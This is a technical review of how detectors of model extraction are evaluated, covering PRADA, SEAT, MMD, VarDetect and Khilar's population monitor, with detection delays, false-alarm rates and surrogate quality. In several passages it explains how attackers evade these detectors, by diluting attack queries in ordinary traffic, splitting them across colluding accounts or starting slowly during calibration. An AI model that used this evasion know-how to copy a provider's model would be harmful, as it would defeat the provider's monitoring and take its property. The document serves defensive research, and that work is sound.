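# Evaluating detectors of model extraction: detection delay, attacker budget and false alarms

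## What does an extraction detector do, and how is it tested?

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who has access to it only as a user. Many companies keep a trained model on their own servers and let customers send it queries over the internet, such as a photograph to be labeled or a question to be answered in a paragraph. The model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, stay on the server, but a customer who collects enough answers can train a second model to answer in much the same way. The original model is called the *victim model* and the copy is called the *surrogate*. An extraction detector is a program the provider runs to score incoming queries and raise an alarm when they look like an attempt to build a surrogate.

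### From queries to a surrogate

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on image classifiers as a loop. The attacker sends a small set of images to the victim model and trains a first surrogate on the answers. The attacker then makes new images, often by using the current surrogate to alter the old ones, sends them to the victim model and trains again. The loop ends when the attacker runs out of queries. Some attackers want the surrogate so that they can stop paying for the service. Others want to practice on it, because an image with small changes that fool the surrogate will often fool the victim model too. Attacks on language models are usually simpler. The attacker sends prompts, collects the replies and trains a smaller language model to imitate them.

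The *attacker budget* is either the number of queries an attacker can send or the number needed to train a surrogate of a stated quality. Prices and rate limits determine how many the attacker can send. The number needed depends on what the attacker wants and already has. For example, a small model that can't do arithmetic takes more queries to train than one that only has to learn a format.

The natural measure of a surrogate classifier's quality is *agreement*, the share of test inputs on which it gives the same answer as the victim. Agreement differs from accuracy because reproducing the victim's mistakes raises agreement but lowers accuracy. The choice of test inputs matters because a surrogate can match its victim on random noise while failing on handwritten digits. Juuti and colleagues compute agreement separately on real test images, with equal weight for rare and common classes, and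 on 4,000 random points of the input space. For free text, "the same answer" has no obvious meaning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, therefore report both the surrogate's accuracy on six public question sets and the similarity in wording and meaning between its replies and the victim's on 3,000 open-ended prompts.

### Why detectors judge many queries together

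A single query seldom reveals an attack. As Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) point out in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, attackers take their text from ordinary sources, such as encyclopedia sentences, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions. A nurse and an attacker might send the same question about the dose of a drug. A large set of queries can reveal more, because an attacker wants to cover the whole subject, and a thousand questions that work through pharmacology do not much resemble a thousand questions from nurses. With images the sign can be cruder, since pictures that a program derived from one another lie at suspiciously regular distances.

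Detectors therefore make each decision on a *window*, which is a batch of queries or a period of time. A window may hold queries from one account or many. A larger window gives the detector more evidence but delays its decision.

Most detectors turn the window into a single number and raise an alarm when it crosses a chosen threshold. Providers rarely have labelled examples of attacks, and have none of attacks that nobody has tried yet, but they have plenty of old traffic. *Calibration* means setting the threshold from past traffic that the provider assumes to be benign, for instance so that only 1% of past windows would have exceeded it. If an attack was already running in that traffic, calibration counts it as normal use.

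Two rates describe the result of a test. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign units that raise an alarm, and the *detection rate* is the share of attack units that do. The unit may be a query, a window, a user or a week, and a rate is hard to interpret without it. Researchers estimate the false-positive rate by running the detector on a *benign stream*, a sequence of queries from users who are not extracting the model.

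### One stream of 1,000 queries

An invented example shows how these quantities depend on one another. One account sends 1,000 attack queries, and the detector scores each window of 100 after the provider has answered them. The ten scores are 0.8, 1.1, 1.0, 1.9, 2.6, 3.4, 3.1, 3.8, 3.6 and 3.9. The early windows score low because the attack starts with ordinary-looking queries. The provider has scored many past benign windows and is considering three thresholds.

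| Threshold | Benign windows above it | First alarm | Benign users with at least one alarm in ten windows | Agreement of a surrogate trained on the answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5% | after 400 queries | 40% | 71% |
| 2.5 | 1% | after 500 queries | 10% | 75% |
| 3.3 | 0.1% | after 600 queries | 1% | 78% |

The *detection delay* is the number of attack queries that the service answers before the first alarm. Here it is 400, 500 or 600. With windows of 100 queries, the delay is always a multiple of 100, and it is at least 100 unless the provider withholds the answers until the window is scored. The last column gives the *capability at alarm*, which is the quality of the surrogate that the attacker can train on the answers received by then.

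Raising the threshold from 1.8 to 3.3 means that the provider answers 200 more of the attacker's queries before the alarm, and the copy's agreement with the original model rises by seven points. The share of ordinary users who ever see an alarm falls from 40% to 1%. These percentages assume that a user's windows are independent. Real users have habits, so the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on a smaller group of people. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much agreement makes a copy worth having, which the detector does not measure. All three alarms come too late if a copy is worth having at 70% agreement, but if it is worthless below 90%, the provider can use the highest threshold and lose nothing.

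The example also yields two detection rates. The detector catches the attack at every threshold, so its rate by stream is 100%, but it flags only seven, six or four windows out of ten, depending on the threshold. Both rates are correct, but a reader who sees only one may badly misjudge the detector.

### What the main detectors measure

PRADA follows one client at a time. For each new image it computes the distance to the nearest earlier image that the victim model put in the same class. To save memory it skips earlier images that lay very close to one already stored. Juuti and colleagues start from a geometric fact: distances between random points in a bounded space come close to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They expect the distances of an ordinary client to do the same. An attacker who makes new images by moving old ones a fixed step produces many distances of nearly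 the same size, and the curve grows spikes. PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where the $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar{x}$ is their mean, and the $a_i$ are constants that come from the expected order of a normal sample. $W$ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. The alarm sounds when $W$ falls below the threshold, so for PRADA a higher threshold means a more sensitive detector, the reverse of the invented example. The test begins only when the client has produced more than 100 distances, which puts a floor under the detection delay.

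SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) counts pairs of similar queries. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a trained encoder maps an account's queries into a space where similar inputs lie close together, and the detector computes the share of pairs closer than a cutoff. A program that derives each query from the previous one produces many such pairs. Liu and colleagues adapted SEAT to text by setting the cutoff at the 99th percentile of similarity between benign queries. Their version raises an alarm when a window of queries has unusually many or unusually few similar pairs.

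The maximum mean discrepancy test, or MMD, leaves the relations inside one account aside and measures how far a window lies from past benign traffic. An encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A kernel $k$ then gives the similarity of two embeddings, close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. For a window $X$ of $m$ queries and a benign batch $Y$ of $n$ queries the statistic is

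$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The statistic is the average similarity within the window, plus the average similarity within the benign batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both come from the same source, a query resembles the other batch as much as its own, and the statistic is about zero. Liu and colleagues average it over 20 benign batches. To set the threshold, they compare 1,000 pairs of benign batches and take the 95th percentile. The false alarm rate on benign windows should be lower than the roughly 5% this threshold suggests, because an average of 20 comparisons fluctuates less than a single comparison.

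An attacker can also divide the queries among *colluding accounts*, all under its control, as in a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2026 with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account then sends a modest number of queries and may look ordinary. Population monitors therefore look for groups of accounts whose behaviour shifts in the same way. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives the most developed example. Each week, the monitor summarises the topics of each account's queries as a list of numbers and subtracts the average for senders over the preceding four weeks, which leaves the account's deviation from normal traffic. If fifty accounts all send unusually many mathematics queries, their deviations point in the same direction, and the leading eigenvector of the table of similarities between accounts (roughly, the strongest shared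 direction in it) identifies them.

The monitor then gives the selected group a "two-scale" score, which is high when the group concentrates on a broad topic without the near-identical wording that groups of ordinary users tend to share. It sets its alarm threshold using the scores of whole past weeks. Khilar insists on whole weeks because ordinary users also send similar queries at the same time. A homework deadline, for example, sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a threshold set without accounting for this would cause a false alarm at every deadline.

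Two variants of the monitor differ in how they select the group. *Hollowed selection* removes each account's similarity to itself and scales all deviations to the same length, so that an account with one extreme interest cannot dominate the table. *Multi-outlier selection* examines up to twenty candidate groups instead of one and keeps the highest score.

### Four evaluations

Most of the numbers on these detectors come from four studies, whose designs differ enough that the numbers cannot be compared directly.

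Juuti and colleagues used PRADA to protect two kinds of image classifier, one for MNIST handwritten digits (ten classes) and one for GTSRB German traffic signs (43 classes). They replayed four attacks, two from earlier work and two of their own, one query at a time and in the original order. They ran PRADA after each query and recorded how many queries had been sent when it first raised an alarm, which directly measures detection delay. To measure false alarms, they simulated 30 benign clients, each of which sent 6,000 randomly chosen images from one of several collections. They divided each stream into 120 chunks of 50 queries and counted a chunk with at least one alert as one false positive. Random draws make the test easier for a detector that expects random-looking distances, so they added a harder case with runs of 30 pictures of the same road sign from a shrinking distance, as a camera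 in a moving car would send.

The June 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues moves to text. It pairs a set of attack queries with a set of normal queries fourteen times, using attacks from four families. In one pair, the attacker generates medical questions, and the normal queries are medical questions from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. In another, the attacker wraps reading-comprehension questions in a template, and the normal queries are the same kind of question without it. Most of the remaining pairs compare text derived from Wikipedia with a standard research dataset, such as film reviews or news items. A detector can separate those sets by the type of text, which is easier than distinguishing an attacker from a customer with similar interests.

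Each window in that study holds 1,500 queries, of which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% come from the attacker, so the smallest attack is 75 queries among 1,425 benign ones. For every pair and share, the researchers drew 50 windows, plus 50 purely benign windows to measure the false-positive rate, and repeated this with three random seeds. They gave MMD, PRADA, SEAT and four other methods the same embeddings and benign calibration data. Because they drew the windows at random from a pool, with no order in time, they could measure the detection rate per window but not the detection delay for a running attack.

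The October 2026 benchmark from Liu and colleagues, which has the same first author, is much broader, covering six attacks on language models and ten defences. Only three of the defences are query detectors, again MMD, PRADA and SEAT. The others alter the victim's answers or examine a finished model for signs of copying. The detectors assess queries in batches of 50, so each attack's budget of 1,000 queries makes 20 batches. The detector results cover two sets of queries, one from the SeqKD attack and one from QEDKS. SeqKD takes its prompts from a fixed pool, four fifths of them from a public log of real chatbot conversations. QEDKS expands three starting questions into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups to the victim's own answers. Three other attacks draw on the same pool as SeqKD, so a detector that uses only queries has little basis for telling them apart.

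This test measures false positives on only four batches of benign queries. Of the 1,000 benign queries, 800 are used for calibration, and the remaining 200 make up the four batches. The false-positive rate per batch can therefore only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and a reported zero means that the detector raised no alarm on four batches.

Khilar uses real traffic in its original order. The data are the English messages in WildChat, with each hashed IP address treated as one account. Khilar made all design choices on a 56-week log, using the last 24 weeks for testing, then froze the monitor and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used in the design. This guards against a common problem in which a researcher adjusts a detector while looking at the test data and ends up with one that fits only those data.

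Khilar replaces benign accounts in each test window with 50 colluding ones. Together they send about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 per account, to match the volume of a typical user. Their prompts come from collections of mathematics problems, programming tasks and general instructions, or from real users' messages. A detection counts only if the monitor raises an alarm with the campaign present and raises none without it. To measure what the attacker gains, Khilar trains a small language model on the prompts and answers of each campaign and tests it on school mathematics problems. The main weakness is the small scale of the test. The windows hold between 64 and 364 accounts, and the colluders make up 14 to 50% of them, whereas a large provider might face 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts.

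| Evaluation | Data | Decision unit | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juuti and colleagues | Images of digits and traffic signs | One client's stream, tested again at every query; false alarms per chunk of 50 | Four attacks, one client each |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2026 | Fourteen pairs of attack and normal text | Window of 1,500 queries | Four attack families, 5 to 100% of the window |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | Chatbot prompts and public question sets | Batch of 50 queries | Two query sets of 1,000 |
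| Khilar | WildChat, 24 development and 17 untouched weeks | One week of traffic from a group of accounts | 50 colluding accounts, about 1,640 queries a week in total |

All four studies also include some form of *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the detector and changes the attack in response. Without one, a test covers only attackers who take no countermeasures. Juuti and colleagues estimate how many useless extra queries an attacker would have to send to make the distances look normal again. In June, Liu and colleagues altered the query selection of one attack in two ways and measured both the detection rate and the quality of the surrogate. Khilar tries several changes, including mixing ordinary messages into every colluding account and starting the campaign slowly during the calibration weeks. The two adaptive attacks in the October benchmark paraphrase or translate the victim's answers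 after they arrive. This leaves the queries unchanged, so these attacks test the defences that mark answers but not MMD, PRADA or SEAT.

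## How many queries pass before the alarm?

For PRADA, Juuti and colleagues give the detection delay next to the false-positive rate, per chunk of 50 benign queries, at the same threshold.

| Victim model and threshold | Benign chunks with an alarm | Tramèr attack | Papernot attack | T-RND attack | Color attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not run |
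| MNIST digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| GTSRB signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | no alarm | 550 |
| GTSRB signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | no alarm | 480 |
| GTSRB signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without the road-sign sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The delays range from 120 to 5,560 queries, and most of the difference comes from the attack scripts. The Papernot, T-RND and Color attacks begin with ten natural images per class (100 digits for MNIST or 430 traffic signs for GTSRB), then send synthetic images derived from the earlier ones. The Tramèr attack sends random points of the input space for its first 5,000 queries, then searches for points near the boundary between two classes. Juuti and colleagues point out that most alarms come soon after the switch. PRADA detects the Papernot and T-RND attacks on MNIST 20 to 40 queries after it, and the attacks it catches on GTSRB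 at most 120 queries after it. For the Tramèr attack, the alarm comes 560 queries after the switch on MNIST and 20 on GTSRB.

The delay therefore depends partly on when the script switches. If the Papernot attacker had owned 3,000 photographs of traffic signs and sent them first, PRADA would probably have raised the alarm a little after 3,000 queries, with no change in the detector. An attacker with enough natural images doesn't need to switch. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) object in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* that PRADA cannot detect attacks that use natural photographs from outside the victim's subject, which they consider the most potent kind.

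PRADA's warm-up also adds to the detection delay on MNIST. PRADA runs no test until it has more than 100 distances, and the first image in each class adds none because there is no earlier image to compare it with. With ten classes, the first test comes at about query 111. The attacks switch to synthetic images at query 100, and the alarm for the Papernot attack comes at query 120, about nine queries after the first test, so warm-up accounts for most of the delay between the switch and the alarm. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, the first test comes at about query 144, well before the switch at query 430.

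PRADA misses the T-RND attack on GTSRB at the two lower thresholds because the attack changes its images by a large step, and the resulting distances resemble those between natural traffic signs. A threshold of 0.94 catches it at 440 queries but raises many false alarms on images from a camera approaching a road sign. Juuti and colleagues left this benign stream out of the false-positive rate for that threshold, which is why the rate in the table seems to fall from 0.6% to 0.1% as the detector becomes more sensitive. They accept the 5,000 queries that pass before PRADA detects the Tramèr attack because that attack copies neural networks slowly, but this is a claim about the surrogate's quality and needs its own evidence.

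### Other early detectors

One earlier monitor does not count queries at all. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed it for decision trees, models that sort an input through a series of simple tests until it reaches a leaf with an answer. For each user, the monitor trains its own tree on the queries and answers so far, as an attacker would. It then measures how well that tree sorts a validation set $S$ supplied by the model's owner. The measure is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the correct labels once the tree has divided the examples among its leaves. The user's extraction status compares the user's tree $T_u$ with the owner's tree $T_O$:

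$$\text{status}_u = 100 \times \frac{IG(S, T_u)}{IG(S, T_O)}$$

If the owner's tree removes 1.5 bits of uncertainty and the user's tree removes 1.2, the status is 80%. The owner chooses the status at which the monitor sends a warning.

An efficient attacker reaches the threshold after fewer queries than a wasteful one, but both have learned about the same amount when the warning comes. That amount is closer to what an owner wants to know than PRADA's count. The drawback is that an honest customer who asks enough varied questions will also reach the threshold, because the status depends on what a user could have learned, regardless of intent. The monitor must also be able to train a plausible surrogate for every user, which takes little compute for a decision tree but would take a lot for a language model.

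Even for trees, monitoring more users takes more computing resources, so Kesarwani and colleagues add a lighter version. It stores only the smallest and largest value of each input feature that the user has tried in each leaf. A leaf is a box in the input space, so these values define a box within it where every point gets the same answer. The fraction of the input space that the stored boxes fill shows how much of the model the user has mapped.

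Pal and colleagues' detector, VarDetect, returns to a fixed count. It keeps each user's latest 100 images and makes no decision until it has all 100. A neural network turns each image into 32 numbers and is trained to place the victim's training images in one region and noisy copies of them in another. After each new query, VarDetect computes the MMD between the stored images and the training images, and raises an alarm if the MMD exceeds a chosen threshold. The earliest alarm therefore comes just after 100 queries, close to PRADA's earliest on MNIST. Because VarDetect discards old images, an attacker's ordinary-looking early queries no longer affect the result after another 100 queries.

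The tests of VarDetect use two kinds of benign user. One sends images like the training data, and the other sends images of related classes absent from that data. The attackers send random noise, altered natural images or unrelated photographs. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect let the first kind of benign user through. At 0.5 it let both kinds through and still flagged all three attacks, though the unrelated photographs were the hardest to reject. These results give only a yes or no for each kind of user, which is much coarser than a false-positive rate over many users.

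SEAT's results are measured in accounts, not queries. Liu and colleagues' summary in their June study says that fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts raised an alarm across 13 sets of image queries, and that attackers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. If the provider closes an account at its first alarm, the delay determines how many answers each account yields. With a delay of 100 queries, for example, an attacker who needs 5,000 answers needs 50 accounts. The delay can therefore be calculated from the number of accounts, but only if the attacker's query budget is known.

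### Why windows impose a minimum delay

A window detector can't raise an alarm until its first window fills. The June study by Liu and colleagues shows the downside of a smaller window. On five of their fourteen pairs of attack and normal text, they varied the MMD detector's window from 100 to 1,500 queries while keeping the attacker's share of the window fixed. The last column below converts their detection rates into a delay, assuming that windows are independent and that every attack has the average detection rate.

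| Attacker's share | Window | Attack queries in each window | Detection rate per window | Average attack queries up to the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 1.2% | 417 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 75 | 74.4% | 101 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 4.8% | 208 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 93.6% | 160 |

The small window almost never catches an attack with a 5% share. Its detection rate of 1.2% is no higher than the largest false-positive rate in the experiment (the rates ranged from 0.0 to 1.2%, depending on the window size), so the 417 queries may be the wait for a false alarm. With the large window, the same attack gets about 101 answers before the alarm.

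The MMD formula explains why size matters so much. If a share $\rho$ of the window comes from the attacker, the window's distribution differs from benign traffic by $\rho$ times the difference between pure attack and benign traffic. MMD² squares this, so the signal is proportional to $\rho^2$. The random variation of the statistic between benign windows of $n$ queries shrinks roughly as $1/n$. The ratio of signal to noise therefore grows as

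$$\rho^2 n$$

The strength of the detector's evidence depends on the square of the attacker's share of queries multiplied by the number of queries in the window. This product is 3.75 for a 5% share and a window of 1,500 queries. An attacker with a 10% share reaches the same value in a window of 375 queries, and one with a 2.5% share reaches it in 6,000. These windows contain about 38 attack queries at a 10% share, 75 at 5% and 150 at 2.5%. So an attacker who hides in twice as much ordinary traffic gets about twice as many answers before the detector has equally strong evidence.

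A window large enough to detect the diluted attack is much too large for an undiluted one. The detector caught every window that contained only attack queries, but if such a window covers a single account, the provider has answered 1,500 attack queries by the time it fills. The October benchmark tests its query detectors on 1,000 queries from each attack, so a window of 1,500 would never fill. A provider could run several window sizes at once, or move a window forward one query at a time as VarDetect does, but either choice means more tests on the same traffic and more chances of a false alarm.

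Changing the alarm threshold has a smaller effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from the 95th percentile of benign comparisons to the 90th, the detection rate for a 5% share rose from 74.4% to 83.6%. By the same calculation as in the table, the alarm then comes about 11 attack queries sooner. False positives rose from 0.0% to 1.6% of benign windows.

### Detection in batches of 50

In the October benchmark by Liu and colleagues, each batch comes either entirely from an attack or entirely from benign users.

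| Queries | Detector | Attack batches flagged, out of 20 | Benign batches flagged, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | MMD | 0 | 0 |
| SeqKD | PRADA | 1 | 1 |
| SeqKD | SEAT | 1 | 0 |
| QEDKS | MMD | 20 | 0 |
| QEDKS | PRADA | 0 | 1 |
| QEDKS | SEAT | 20 | 0 |

MMD and SEAT flag every QEDKS batch. If the batches follow the order of arrival, the delay is 50 queries, the smallest that the design can record. With the same batch size, both detectors find almost nothing in the SeqKD queries, and MMD raises no alarm in 1,000 queries. The difference comes from the source of the queries, which are templates and follow-ups in QEDKS and mostly real chatbot prompts in SeqKD.

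SEAT flags one SeqKD batch in 20, which is hardly evidence of detection, because Liu and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 5% of benign calibration batches would also fall beyond them. At that rate, an ordinary user would set off an alarm about once every 1,000 queries. A detection delay of several hundred queries therefore means little, since benign users would set off their first alarm after about as many.

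PRADA's zero on QEDKS may be partly due to how the benchmark sets the alarm. The benchmark uses only an upper cutoff for PRADA, so a batch with an unusually low score passes. In the June study's tests on its own text data, raising an alarm for both unusually high and unusually low scores increased PRADA's average detection rate by 30.4 percentage points compared with a one-sided alarm. Attack text can evidently be too regular or too irregular, depending on the attack.

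### Attacks that never set off the alarm

If an attack raises no alarm, the detection delay is longer than the stream of queries that the researchers observed. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. In a medical trial, for example, the survival times of patients who are still alive at the end are known only to exceed the time they were observed. For the T-RND attack on GTSRB, Juuti and colleagues use 6,680 queries when they estimate the effort needed to evade PRADA. If the detection test used the same stream, the delay at the threshold of 0.87 is more than 6,680 queries.

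Averaging only the attacks that the detector caught discards this information. At 0.87, the three recorded delays on GTSRB are 430, 550 and 5,020 queries, with a mean of 2,000. If PRADA had also missed the Tramèr attack, the mean would fall to 490, and the detector would seem four times as fast despite catching fewer attacks. Entering the attack that PRADA did miss as 6,680 queries helps a little, but it gives only a lower bound of 3,170 for the true mean.

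A better summary is the average number of answers an attack receives within a fixed query budget. With a budget of 1,000 queries and the threshold at 0.87, the Papernot attack receives 430 answers, the Color attack 550, and the other two all 1,000. The average is 745, and it falls to about 578 with the threshold at 0.94. These averages don't depend on assumptions about what happens after query 1,000, and a missed attack raises them, as it should. The budget should be based on how many answers are needed to make a useful surrogate.

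Khilar uses the median week of the first alarm, which can be calculated even when some runs are censored because they end without an alarm, as long as at least half of the runs raise one. A mean over only the runs with alarms would leave out the undetected attackers, who made up 75% of runs in one combination of detector and alarm rule. The basic version of the population monitor detected a campaign of mathematics questions in its first week, after about 1,640 queries across all accounts. When half of each account's queries were ordinary messages, the median was week 3 in the development data. In later data not used for development, the monitor raised no alarm within 16 weeks, so the delay there exceeds 26,000 queries.

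Some detectors have no median detection delay because they flag fewer than half of attack streams. In June, Liu and colleagues tested PRADA on text with its original rules, and it raised an alarm on 49.0% of attack streams and 51.6% of benign streams. Whatever its average delay on the attacks it flagged, customers were slightly more likely than attackers to trigger an alarm.

### The shortest possible delay

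Statistical theory gives a rough lower limit on the delay of any detector that looks only at queries. Khilar takes it from the work of Abraham Wald, who developed sequential testing in the 1940s. Suppose that benign queries follow a distribution $P_0$ and attack queries follow $P_1$, that the queries are independent, and that the detector knows both distributions. After each query $x$ it adds

$$\ln \frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

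to a running sum. The term is positive if the query is more typical of the attack and negative if it is more typical of ordinary use. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$. At that point the whole stream is $1/\alpha$ times as probable under attack as under ordinary use, and benign traffic produces such a stream with a probability of at most $\alpha$.

During an attack, the sum grows on average by the relative entropy $D(P_1 \| P_0)$ per query, a measure of how much the attack distribution differs from the benign one. The average delay is therefore about

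$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D(P_1 \| P_0)}$$

and no other test with the same error rates has a shorter one on average.

Khilar applies this to an attacker who wants answers on one topic and otherwise imitates ordinary users as closely as possible. If the topic makes up a share $p$ of benign queries and a share $c$ of the attacker's, the relative entropy per query is

$$d(c \| p) = c \ln\frac{c}{p} + (1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p}$$

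In Khilar's data $p$ is 1.48%. If an attacker whose accounts the provider already watches raises the share to 10%, each query on the topic adds $\ln(0.10/0.0148)$, or 1.91, to the sum, and each other query subtracts 0.09. The sum then grows by an average of $0.10 \times 1.91 - 0.90 \times 0.09$, or about 0.11, per query. For an error probability of 1% the sum must reach $\ln 100$, or 4.6, so the average delay is about 42 queries.

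Two queries on the topic add only 3.8 to the running sum, which is below the alarm threshold of 4.6, so no alarm is possible before the third. Three are enough if they arrive within the first 15 queries, and four are enough if they arrive within the first 37. Because each query on the topic raises the sum by 1.91, the sum is usually somewhat above 4.6 when the alarm is raised, and the real average is a little higher than 42 queries.

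| Topic's share of the attacker's queries | Relative entropy per query | Queries needed at 1% error | Queries needed at 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.006 | 753 | 1,130 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 175 | 263 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 42 | 63 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 9 | 14 |
| 50% | 1.42 | 3 | 5 |

Reducing the error probability tenfold lengthens the delay by only half. The attacker's restraint matters far more. When the attacker's share $c$ is close to the benign share $p$, the relative entropy is approximately $(c-p)^2 / (2p(1-p))$, so an attacker who halves the excess roughly quadruples the delay, but also collects fewer useful answers per query. At a share of 3%, about 23 of the 753 queries are on the topic, and ordinary users would have sent 11 of those anyway.

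Real detectors fall far short of this limit in the cases that matter. Khilar built a campaign in which half of the queries were real users' messages on mathematics. The table gives a delay of three queries for such a campaign, but the three versions of the population monitor caught it in at most 4% of the untouched weeks. The monitors had to find the campaign's accounts among all the others without knowing which topic to count, whereas the calculation assumes that the provider knows both the accounts and the topic. The calculation also assumes that queries are independent, but a student doing homework may send ten mathematics questions in a row, and the running sum would pass 4.6 at the third.

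### False alarms during a long watch

The 1% in Wald's test is the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. A weekly threshold with a 1% false-positive rate gives a much weaker guarantee, because each week adds another chance of a false alarm. Over 16 independent weeks, the probability of at least one is 15%. In Khilar's untouched weeks, the actual rate was slightly under 2% per week, which gives about 25% over 16 weeks, and about a quarter of the runs without a campaign raised an alarm in that time. The monitor used this weekly rule when it caught the mathematics campaign in the "first week".

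Khilar also tried a rule that keeps the probability of any false alarm at 1% over the whole watch. It ranks each week's score among the scores of past benign windows and accumulates the evidence from the ranks. Under this rule, the mathematics campaign set off the basic monitor in week 3 instead of week 1, after about 4,900 queries instead of 1,640. Much of this delay is unavoidable with so short a history. With 320 past windows, even a top-ranked score adds at most 2.24 to a sum that must reach 4.6, so the most blatant campaign would still take at least three weeks to detect. Khilar did not run this rule on hollowed selection, the version that copes best with ordinary messages mixed into the attack, and calls the delay for that combination the most important number that the study did not measure.

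A one-off test is also slower to detect an attack that starts late. In the example with a share of 10%, an ordinary user's sum falls by about 0.06 per query. After 500 ordinary queries it is near −30, and an attack that begins then needs about 320 queries to raise it to 4.6, compared with 42 for an attack from a new account. PRADA may share this problem, since it keeps every distance since the client's first query. However, it needed only 20 queries to detect the switch in the Tramèr attack on GTSRB, which came after 5,000 earlier queries.

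In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative-sum test, which resets the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero. An attacker then can't use a long innocent history to offset later suspicious queries. But a sum that keeps resetting will eventually cross any threshold by chance, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is no longer a useful measure, and the provider specifies the mean time between false alarms instead. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that if this mean is a large number $\gamma$ of queries, the shortest achievable worst-case delay is about $\ln(\gamma)/D$.

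When the detector is set to one false alarm per 10,000 queries, the attacker who raises the topic's share to 10% gets about 84 answers before the alarm, twice as many as in the one-off test. An account that sends 33 queries a week, the average in Khilar's campaigns, would trigger a false alarm about once in six years. A provider with 100,000 such accounts would still get about 330 false alarms a week.

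## How good is the surrogate when the alarm sounds?

A detection delay of 130 queries is short if the attacker needs 100,000 answers but too long if 100 are enough. The number needed depends on what the surrogate is for, what data the attacker already has and which model training starts from.

### What a useful surrogate can be

An attacker needs task accuracy to replace a paid service, agreement to predict the victim's behaviour, and *transfer* to fool the victim model. Transfer is how often images altered to fool the surrogate also fool the victim. Juuti and colleagues measure it with a targeted test, in which the victim must give a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, and a non-targeted test, in which any wrong answer counts.

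A surrogate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. When Juuti and colleagues first compared attacks on MNIST, the Tramèr attack reached the highest agreement on random points of the input space. On real digits, its agreement after 102,400 queries was only 6.3%, worse than guessing among ten digits, and its targeted transfer was 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for random noise of the same size. PRADA takes more than 5,000 queries to detect this attack, but the delay is harmless to an owner who cares about real digits. These results support the researchers' claim that the attack copies neural networks slowly.

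Language models show the same divergence. In the October benchmark by Liu and colleagues, an attack called GAD trains the surrogate against a second model that tries to tell its replies from the victim's. With 1,000 queries, the GAD surrogate solved 86.1% of school mathematics problems but only 35.1% of MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Model Leeching, an attack that keeps only the parsed answer from each of the victim's replies, scored 77.5% and 63.4% on the same two tests. The Model Leeching surrogate's average over six tests was within 0.1 points of the best attack, but its replies scored only 0.073 for similarity to the victim's, on a scale where unrelated English text scores about 0 and identical text scores 1. QEDKS reached 0.349. Model Leeching could therefore suit an attacker who wants exam answers, but one who wants an assistant that sounds like the original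 would need a different attack.

None of these measures separates what the victim supplied from what the attacker already had. For that, one needs the gain

$$G(n) = Q(n) - Q_0$$

where $Q(n)$ is the quality of the surrogate after $n$ answers and $Q_0$ is the quality of the best model that the attacker could train with the same data and effort but without the victim. The gain is the only part that a detector can affect. Researchers seldom measure $Q_0$, and several of the results below are hard to interpret without it.

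### PRADA's alarms and the quality of the copy

Juuti and colleagues report PRADA's delays and the quality of the surrogates separately, but they suggest a way to connect the two. Most alarms come soon after the attacker has sent the natural seed images, ten per class, so a surrogate trained on the seeds alone gives a fair estimate of the attacker's capability when the alarm sounds. The estimate is slightly too low because the attacker has also received answers to between 10 and 120 synthetic images by then, except in the Papernot attack on GTSRB, which triggers the alarm at query 430, before any synthetic images are sent.

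| Victim and attack | First alarm, in queries | Agreement: seeds only | Agreement: full attack | Targeted transfer: seeds only | Targeted transfer: full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Papernot | 120 | 40.0% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| MNIST, T-RND | 130 to 140 | 82.9% | 97.9% | 6.5% | 39.3% |
| GTSRB, Papernot | 430 | 4.8% | 16.9% | 2.4% | 41.1% |
| GTSRB, T-RND | 440, or no alarm | 32.0% | 47.6% | 16.9% | 84.8% |
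| GTSRB, Color | 440 to 550 | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.9% | 27.5% |

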